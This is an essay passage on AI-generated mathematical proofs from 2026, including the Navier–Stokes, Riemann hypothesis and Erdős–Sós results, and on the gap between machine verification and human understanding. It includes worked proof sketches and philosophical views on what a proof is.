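Tao's wiki stops before the three biggest releases of 2026. In September OpenAI published a proof about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it published 722 more manuscripts. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who had posted the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians now accept much of this work as correct but can explain far less of it.

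Several signs suggest that nobody has yet explained a proof:

- Only the people or company behind it have written an account of it.
- Nobody has stated a key idea from which an expert could rebuild it.
- Nobody else has used its method on another problem.
- Experts who call it correct rely on Lean's check and not on the argument.

None of these applied for long to the unit distance disproof, because outside mathematicians shortened the proof and reused its idea within eight days.

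The signs don't show whether anyone has tried to explain the proof. When an attempt fails, a reader can usually say where, as Kuzniak and Vivier did for AlphaGeometry's 110-step proof. The failure may be temporary, as theirs was. If nobody has reported a failed attempt, the most likely explanation may be that nobody has had time to look.

This was the position in late November 2026:

| | Navier–Stokes | October manuscripts | Riemann hypothesis |
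| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released | A 166-page paper and Lean code | 722 manuscripts, with Lean code for some | Lean code and a four-page note |
| Formal check | The whole theorem | About 300 results | The whole theorem |
| Outside accounts | Two long papers | Scattered analyses | A partial guide to the code |
| Attempts to read it | Failures, then a full rewrite | A few reported failures | Under way |

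### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without bound in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announces a proof that it can. About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize it in Lean.

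The theorem is about a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force. This is one of the official versions of the problem, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people mean the version without a force, which the proof doesn't address. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced a stronger result on 20 November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

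The first experts to read OpenAI's paper learned little from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says that it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complains that the paper doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones. But he reports a consensus that the proof is correct, because the Lean code compiled.

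Two mathematicians at Fudan University have since written a full account. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, rebuild the flow at the centre of the proof. The companion paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026), followed in November and shows how to correct that flow. In outline, with λ for a length that shrinks to 0 as the singularity approaches, the argument goes like this:

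1. Start with a spinning column of fluid whose radius is proportional to λ and whose length is proportional to λ^(1−δ), for some positive δ below 1/200. Its speed grows like λ^(−1−δ). Speed squared times volume is then proportional to λ^(1−3δ), which shrinks to 0, so the column's energy stays finite although its speed does not.
2. Put this flow into the equations to find the force it needs. That force also grows without bound, so the column alone proves nothing. The harmful part of the force makes up for a missing transfer of momentum in a ring-shaped region around the axis.
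3. Add rapid oscillations, or pulses, in that region. An oscillation such as cos x averages to 0, but its square averages to 1/2. The equations contain products of velocities, so the pulses can transfer momentum even though their own velocity averages out. Their speed is about λ^(−1−δ/2), which is slower than the column's, and the square of this speed matches the size of the missing transfer, λ^(−2−δ).
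4. The pulses must also obey the equations. The column's shear first amplifies each pulse, and then viscosity damps it. This limits the directions in which pulses can transfer momentum, so the column has to be one whose missing transfer lies within those limits. Much of Part I deals with this requirement.
5. Use further rounds of pulses and other corrections to shrink the remaining errors until the force is smooth. Near the singularity, these corrections stay inside the ring, so the speed outside it still grows without bound.

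The key idea is that small pulses supply the momentum transfer that a collapsing vortex lacks. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematics, but they changed parts of the argument. They match the whole missing transfer at once, whereas OpenAI's paper begins with the leading part of the transfer, and they explain the innermost region with a new linear model. Someone only paraphrasing the paper would probably not have made these changes, so at least two specialists seem to have followed the argument.

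The rewrite is more than 280 pages long, which is longer than the original. A reader still has to follow the column's profile through more than ten intervals and keep restoring five integral conditions. Both parts are preprints, and it is too early to know whether other specialists find them easier.

The rewrite also helps to correct the first reports of where the idea came from. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents appeared to have completed a strategy of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build singularities from an infinite cascade of layers. Lei and Ren describe those constructions as related but different. In the earlier constructions, the existing flow amplifies ever finer layers, while in the agents' proof, pulses fill a gap in the momentum of a collapsing flow.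 The agents may still have drawn heavily on the earlier work.

Other researchers have made little use of the proof so far. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) uses the proof's coordinates to re-examine an older exact solution, but that doesn't require the argument with pulses.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI posted to GitHub 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Other outlets put the number of results at either more than 400 or 706.

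About 300 of the results had Lean formalizations, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 families, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the company had by then withdrawn three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the results.

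Some readers tried to understand the proofs and failed. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those solved, but thought the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers interviewed by The Verge had found nonsensical explanations, and results that others had already proved.

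These reports, from within about two weeks of the release, cover a handful of manuscripts and contain little information about the rest. For most of the 372 families, it is more likely that no outsider had yet made a serious attempt than that many had tried and failed.

Early praise doesn't show that anyone understands a proof either. The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which equals 0 at certain complex numbers, called its zeros. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all of them have real part 1/2 except the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The October manuscript claims that no zero has real part above 7/8. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that a person who did this would get an instant Fields Medal. He was reacting to the theorem's strength, which an expert can judge without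 reading the proof.

If Alpöge's November proof is right, the October manuscript's theorem follows from it, since 7/8 is greater than 1/2. The manuscript would then matter mainly for its argument. It may be easier to read than most because people edited it for readability.

OpenAI has said it will fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI-produced results. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejects the whole approach. The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'* reports the association's view that releasing over 700 files at once demonstrates power rather than scholarship.

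### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there is no paper presenting the proof. Alpöge, working with Claude, released about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a web page by the GitHub user pengowray, counts 175,187 files. One file states what Alpöge set out to prove, including a generalization of the hypothesis, and another derives that statement from theorems in the other 175,185.

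People could therefore check the statement quickly, even though nobody could read the proof. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, the Lean and mathlib communities announced on 21 November that every file compiled, that the statement matched the original hypothesis, and that the proof used no extra assumptions. They ran several independently written checkers, and Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks. Using several checkers helps because a bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to be in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

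The Clay Institute hasn't recognised the proof and can't do so soon, because it requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

None of these checks required anyone to understand the argument, and Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all of it. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admits to limited mastery of some of the theory, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. His account of the parts that Claude worked out draws on a machine-written summary, and he warns in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* that it "might make zero sense".

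His note does offer a starting point. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement about counting points on certain curves over finite number systems. The core of his method is a nonzero polynomial of degree D with a zero repeated at least m times at each of N points. The polynomial has at most D zeros, counted with repetition, so N is at most D/m. Stepanov used derivatives to show that the zeros repeat, but whole numbers have no derivatives in this sense. Alpöge says he substituted a chain of operations called theta lifts, and that Claude suggested making the chain √X steps long, where X is a quantity in the argument.

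This is a clue to the key idea, but nobody has shown that an expert could rebuild the proof from it. Another GitHub user, jae-63, has written a blueprint that matches the steps in Alpöge's timeline to parts of the code. On pengowray's map, some matches are clear, while others rest on file names or weaker evidence. The map also uses an automatic classifier to assign each file to a field of mathematics. The classifier agrees with a language model's reading only about half the time, so the subject of many files is uncertain. Other researchers are trying to write shorter explanations, and Alpöge says he intends "to write it properly".

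### Why the explanations are missing

The most obvious obstacle with the Riemann proof is its length. Alpöge describes a machine-written prose draft of more than 250,000 pages, about one page for every 68 lines of code. At ten pages an hour and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need more than twelve years to read it. Someone therefore has to find a shorter argument, or a structure that makes most of the pages routine, rather than just turn the code into prose.

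Deleting unused files is unlikely to help much, because pengowray found that every file except the main one is imported by at least one other. This contradicts a Hacker News user's report of 204 files that nothing else referred to. Individual theorems inside the files may still be unnecessary.

There is less evidence that automatic tactics are to blame. They can hide steps, as `nlinarith` did in AlphaProof's scripts, and a reader of the Riemann code has no prose proof to consult. But experts couldn't follow OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper even though it is in prose. Its main problem seems to be that it gives important and routine steps equal emphasis.

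Unfamiliar combinations of theory also make these proofs hard to follow. Alpöge, a number theorist, does not understand some of the number theory in his own proof. To place OpenAI's pulses in context, Lei and Ren cite work on short-wave instabilities and on convex integration, a technique that uses oscillations to produce a chosen average. They also need the theory of self-similar flows. Few readers are likely to know all three well.

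The number of October manuscripts is by itself a serious obstacle. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. An expert who needed only a week for each of the 372 families would take over seven years to read them all. Many experts can share the work, but only a few specialists may be able to read any given manuscript, and they have their own research to do.

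The incentives don't favour exposition either. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates that formalizing OpenAI's 166 pages by hand would have taken 132,800 person-hours, based on a rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page and an assumption that a research page takes 20 times as long. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even a much smaller one would make OpenAI's 17 hours remarkable. Explaining a proof has not sped up as much, so authors can now establish that a theorem is true long before they can explain it. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observes that mathematicians are using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up properly.

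By August, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but Buckmaster called the first machine-written version the most horrendous proof he had ever read. According to Scientific American (2026), they had begun to work through it step by step and rewrite it for other researchers. When they learned that OpenAI had heard about their progress, they published early, and Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers was "AI slop". This is only one case, but it suggests that competition for priority can cut explanation short even when mathematicians want to provide it.

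### Human proofs take time too

Mathematicians can also be slow to understand proofs written without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI assistance and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. According to *Understanding AI*, they are still working through it, and nobody has confirmed that it is correct. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, another of the Millennium problems, in 2002 and 2003. Other mathematicians' detailed accounts, which ran to hundreds of pages, appeared only in 2006.

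By that standard, a lack of explanation in the first weeks is not a sign of failure. Lei and Ren covered the Navier–Stokes proof in about two months, which is fast for a proof of that length.

However, Perelman understood his proof and could answer questions about it in lectures while others worked through the details. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede include this kind of exchange in what they want from a proof. Specialists who get stuck on the Riemann proof have nobody who can answer every question, and Alpöge refers those who doubt his account to the Lean code.

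## Judging whether a reconstruction gives understanding

A reader who has only a written account of a proof can find out how much it explains by trying to use it. The table applies five tests to the short proof for problem 124 given earlier. That proof shows that the powers of several bases, each used at most once, can add up to any positive integer.

| Test | A good answer for problem 124 | What the test can miss |
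| --- | --- | --- |
| State the key idea in a few sentences | List the powers in increasing order. Each is at most 1 more than the sum of those before it, so no total is out of reach. | The reader may have memorised the sentences. |
| Say which hypotheses matter, and where | The proof needs the fractions 1/(d − 1) to total at least 1, and uses this only when it adds up the bases. | A program can produce the same list. |
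| Predict what happens when one of them changes | With only the bases 3 and 4, the fractions total 5/6 and gaps can open. The powers below 64 add up to 61, so 62 and 63 are impossible. | Trying small cases gives the same answer. |
| Prove something new by the same method | Every positive integer is a sum of different numbers from the list 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, …, because each prime is less than twice the one before. | The reader may have copied the steps without knowing why they work. |
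| Give a motivation for the unexpected step | A gap can open only just before a new power, which is a reason to put the powers in order. | The reason may come from hindsight. |

Several AI cases show these weaknesses. AlphaGeometry lists the premises its proofs use, but gives no reason for the points it adds. Van den Essen had a sensible reason for each choice in his derivation of the Jacobian counterexample, but he already knew the finished map.

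Philosophers disagree about what it means to understand a proof. An essay in Boston Review mentions one account that defines it as reconstructing the plan behind the proof, and another that defines it as being able to carry out such reasoning. Stating the idea and giving a motivation test whether a reader knows the plan, while prediction and reuse test the reader's abilities. A reader could do well on one pair of tests and badly on the other.

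Reuse is probably the hardest of the five tests to fake. The proof of problem 728 passed it when Sothanaphan drew from the proof a general theorem that also settled two other problems. The random walks from problem 1196 have helped with several other questions. The Erdős–Sós conjecture is worth working through in detail because mathematicians extended its proof almost at once and their change is easy to see.

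### A counting proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that each join two of them. A tree is a connected graph without closed loops, so a tree with k edges has k + 1 vertices. In the early 1960s Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that every graph with n vertices and more than (k − 1)n/2 edges contains every tree with k edges. This condition on the edges means that vertices have more than k − 1 neighbours on average.

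*Number of edges to force all trees*, a page on the problem, explains that this bound would be the best possible, and that the conjecture is easy to prove for graphs with twice as many edges. No smaller bound works because a graph can consist of separate groups of k vertices, with every pair in a group joined. Each vertex then has k − 1 neighbours, but no group has room for a tree with k + 1 vertices.

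According to *Erdős-Sós via random cyclic orderings* (2026), four mathematicians announced an elaborate proof of the Erdős-Sós conjecture for large k in 2015 but never shared it publicly. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had proved the full conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom call this proof "surprisingly short and elegant".

The proof chooses one vertex of the tree as its root and puts the graph's vertices in a line. It then marks every neighbour of the first vertex in the line. The average number of marks over all possible orderings equals the average number of neighbours per vertex in the graph.

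*The Erdős–Sós Conjecture* (2026), an illustrated exposition of the proof, calls a mark early if the line up to and including that vertex does not yet contain a copy of the tree with its root at the front. Astra's argument shows that a line has at most k − 1 early marks on average. So if the average number of neighbours is above k − 1, some mark is not early, and the graph contains the tree.

A star, which has k edges meeting at one centre, shows where k − 1 comes from. With the centre as root, the kth mark completes a copy of the star, so only the first k − 1 marks can be early. The proof shows that no other tree allows more early marks on average.

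A single line can be much worse. Suppose the graph is a star with three edges and the tree is a path with two edges, rooted at one end. In a quarter of the lines, the star's centre is at the front, and all three marks are early because no two-edge path starts at the centre. In the other lines, the centre has the only mark, which is early only if the centre comes second, as it does in a third of these lines. The average number of early marks is 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1, which is exactly k − 1.

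The general proof starts with a single edge, which has no early marks, and builds the tree with two operations. Each adds at most one early mark per line.

1. **Add a new root.** Attach a new vertex r to the old root x, and make r the root. In each line, set aside the first mark that is not early for the old tree. For each later mark, reverse the line from the front up to that mark. The marked vertex is now at the front, and the old front vertex has the mark. The set-aside mark had already completed a copy of the old tree, so the new front vertex is free to serve as r. Reversing again restores the original line, which means that no two marks can turn into the same one.
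2. **Join two trees at their roots.** Take a mark that is early for the joined tree but not for the first of the two. Find the shortest piece at the front of the line that contains a copy of the first tree. If this piece ends at the mark, set the mark aside, which happens at most once per line. Otherwise, leave the front vertex in place and move the rest of the piece to just behind the mark. The vertices up to the mark now cannot contain the second tree, because the two copies together would have made the joined tree. The mark is therefore early for the second tree. The move can be undone, because the piece ends as soon as it completes a copy of the first tree.

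If the two trees have a and b edges, the joined tree has at most (a − 1) + (b − 1) + 1 early marks per line on average. This is a + b − 1, as required.

### Extending the proof to directed graphs

In a directed graph, each edge is an arrow, called an arc. A directed tree is antidirected if the arcs at each vertex either all point outwards or all point inwards. Five mathematicians, including Louigi Addario-Berry and Stéphan Thomassé, had conjectured that every directed graph with n vertices and more than (k − 1)n arcs contains every antidirected tree with k arcs. This implies the Erdős–Sós conjecture, since each edge of an undirected graph can be replaced by two opposite arcs.

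In *Are trees really just butterflies in disguise?*, Santos, Stein and Williams (2026) had proved an approximate version of the conjecture for some kinds of tree in large, dense directed graphs. They were proofreading the paper when they heard about Astra's proof. They added a short section that proves the whole conjecture and left the rest as it was. The new section adapts Astra's proof and follows an exposition by Bloom, and they report that they wrote it without further use of AI.

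Their main change is to use two kinds of mark. An out-mark means an arc goes from the front vertex to the marked one, and an in-mark means an arc goes the other way. They count out-marks if the root's arcs point outwards and in-marks if the root's arcs point inwards. Every arc has one start and one end, so the two kinds are equally common over all lines.

Joining two trees leaves the root's direction alone, so the same kind of mark works throughout. Adding a new root changes the direction, because r and x are at opposite ends of one arc. But reversing the line also turns in-marks into out-marks and vice versa, so the old argument still works. (They also reverse the part of the line behind the mark, which the argument doesn't need.)

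A reader who has followed this can explain what goes wrong if the tree is not antidirected, as with the path r → x → y. In the smaller tree x → y, the arc at the root points outwards, so the proof would count out-marks. After the reversal, the arc runs from the old front vertex to the new one, but the arc from r to x must run the other way, so the operation that adds a new root fails.

The conjecture is also false for this path. Consider a graph whose vertices form two large groups, with every possible arc from the first group to the second and no others. No path can continue after its first arc, however many arcs there are. Someone who knew only this example would correctly predict that the conjecture has to exclude such paths, without having read the proof. So a better question for the prediction test is which step of the proof fails.

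Other mathematicians also reused the proof. *A short proof of the Erdős–Sós Conjecture* (2026) presents a simplified version in an "(arguably) more natural form" and, with very minor changes, also proves the directed conjecture. *Erdős-Sós via random cyclic orderings* cites eight papers that explain, simplify or extend the method.

But the same paper reports that Astra also proved the directed version and, in two separate runs, an extension to hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two vertices. So a successful extension shows that a method is general, but not that any person understands it. The adaptation by Santos and colleagues is better evidence of understanding because they wrote it themselves, but much of it follows the original closely. Its new observation is that reversing the line exchanges the two kinds of mark.

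### When a "yes" is enough

In 2024, Lean developer Kim Morrison argued in Wieser's forum thread about AlphaProof that a proof can be useful even if nobody ever understands it. A mathematician working on a large problem often comes across a smaller statement that looks plausible and would probably help. Trying to prove it could take weeks, which are wasted if it turns out to be false. Morrison wrote that an "incomprehensible AI" that sometimes answers "Yes" would be incredibly useful here, because the answer supports the mathematician's intuition about where to go next.

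She did care about understanding. Less than two hours earlier, she had called it a little worrying that human and AI mathematicians might not understand each other.

The paper by Santos and colleagues contains a good example of a result that needs only a "yes". In 1980 Stefan Burr conjectured that a directed graph contains every tree with k arcs, whatever their directions, if colouring its vertices so that no arc joins two of the same colour takes at least 2k colours. For antidirected trees, this follows quickly from the directed conjecture:

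1. Delete vertices and arcs until any further deletion would reduce the number of colours needed.
2. Every remaining vertex then has at least 2k − 1 arcs. Otherwise, one could delete it, colour the rest with one colour fewer, and still have a colour left for it.
3. Each arc has two ends, so the n remaining vertices have at least (2k − 1)n/2 arcs between them. This is more than (k − 1)n, and the directed conjecture supplies the tree.

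The directed conjecture is more general than the original Erdős–Sós conjecture, so knowing only that the original was true would not have been enough to prove it. Somebody had to work with the proof of the original. None of this depends on why the directed conjecture is true.

A "yes" also has to be reliable. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) accepts that Lean can greatly strengthen human checking, but warns against treating "Lean-verified" as conclusive by itself. Morrison's mathematician would still have to check that the formal lemma is the one the larger problem needs.

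### Proofs as reasons that people can share

De Toffoli and Duede think proof is special because nobody has to take it on trust. Mathematicians rely on each other's results in practice, but in principle any of them can check the argument alone. To do this they have to be able to follow it, so a proof must be intelligible and shareable. If the only evidence for a theorem is a computer's output, believing it is more like trusting a reliable instrument.

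People can rerun Lean's check themselves, as Michael Rubinstein did for the Riemann proof. They then don't have to trust the person who announced the result, but they only get the same verdict again and learn nothing more about the argument.

Another possible reply is that the word "proof" could come to include arguments nobody can explain, much as the word "program" includes software nobody can explain. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, points out that people call something a program if it runs, even when nobody can explain how it plays chess or recognises a cat. David Hilbert's formal definition of a proof, a list of statements that each follow by fixed rules, includes no condition about readers. But Nesterov adds that, as far as he knows, no mathematician has ever tried to submit an article written strictly to that definition.

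Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) go further in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, arguing that being formalizable is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to do what mathematicians need from it. Their argument supports De Toffoli and Duede's view of the value of a proof, but it gives no reason to doubt a theorem that Lean has checked.

Each side cares about something different in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists have proved many theorems that assume the hypothesis, so reliable confirmation that it is true is already valuable. But The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, objecting that the proof doesn't answer "why?" at all. An explanation may come fairly soon. Techno-Science's *Riemann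 hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge has since called his claim about 250,000 pages a joke, and that colleagues have cut the code to about 76,000 lines. A written account of the ideas is 265 pages long and still incomplete.

### Tao's five stages

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, treats making a proof usable as separate work from finding or checking it. The essay is based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. He divides problem solving into five stages:

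1. Find a proof.
2. Verify it.
3. Explain it clearly.
4. Have other mathematicians digest and accept it.
5. Work it into the standard theory of the field.

In the last stage, mathematicians put a result in its natural generality and find "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this the most valuable stage, and the one AI is least able to speed up. He expects proofs to pile up between the stages, because AI and formalization have mainly sped up the first two.

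He also warns that a rewrite can be too smooth. When people write up their own proofs, they usually leave signs of the hard parts, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. An AI system that polishes the text may remove these signs and make every step look equally easy. Tao recalls that when he was young, he learned Jean Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through Bourgain's papers. Readers could therefore find a polished account pleasant to read and still be unable to predict or reuse anything.

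His own test is whether the authors can show that they could give a clear, correct and properly attributed talk to experts. If they can't, he thinks they should not publish the result. He would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if Lean has verified it. A talk is harder to pass by memorization than a written summary, because listeners can ask questions that the speaker hasn't prepared for.

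But one person's understanding doesn't automatically reach others. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis writes that he never wrote down his best theorem. He announced it as an informal remark on the last slide of a conference talk, and the proof felt obvious to him. Nobody who missed the talk could have learned much from it. The same is true of the unpublished 2015 proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, even if its authors could have explained it in person. Astra's proof, which anyone can read, has been more useful to other mathematicians.

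*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) relays Tao's complaint that AI results often come from people who cannot answer questions about them, and that these results lead to fewer seminars and collaborations and attract fewer newcomers. The Erdős–Sós proof is a partial exception. It quickly attracted follow-up papers, probably in part because it is short and needs little background.

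### Where the views conflict

These positions often concern different decisions. Morrison wrote about what to work on next, Tao about what to publish, and De Toffoli and Duede about what counts as a proof. *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians* similarly distinguishes convincing people that a claim is true from helping them understand it, and treats claims that serve only as tools as a separate case. A mathematician could, without contradiction, use an unexplained "yes" to plan the next month's work and refuse to publish until somebody could explain it.

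The two views conflict when a published proof depends on a lemma that Lean has verified but nobody can explain. Someone who sees the lemma as a tool might accept the proof, while Tao would presumably call it incomplete. Morrison's argument doesn't settle this, because she defended the lemma only as a guide.

Mathematicians already cite theorems whose proofs they have never read, but normally somebody has read the proof and can say what would happen if a later paper needed a slightly different version of the theorem. If nobody has explained a lemma, the only option would be to ask the machine again. Astra's extensions of its own proof suggest that the machine might well succeed, but its new answer would also need explaining.
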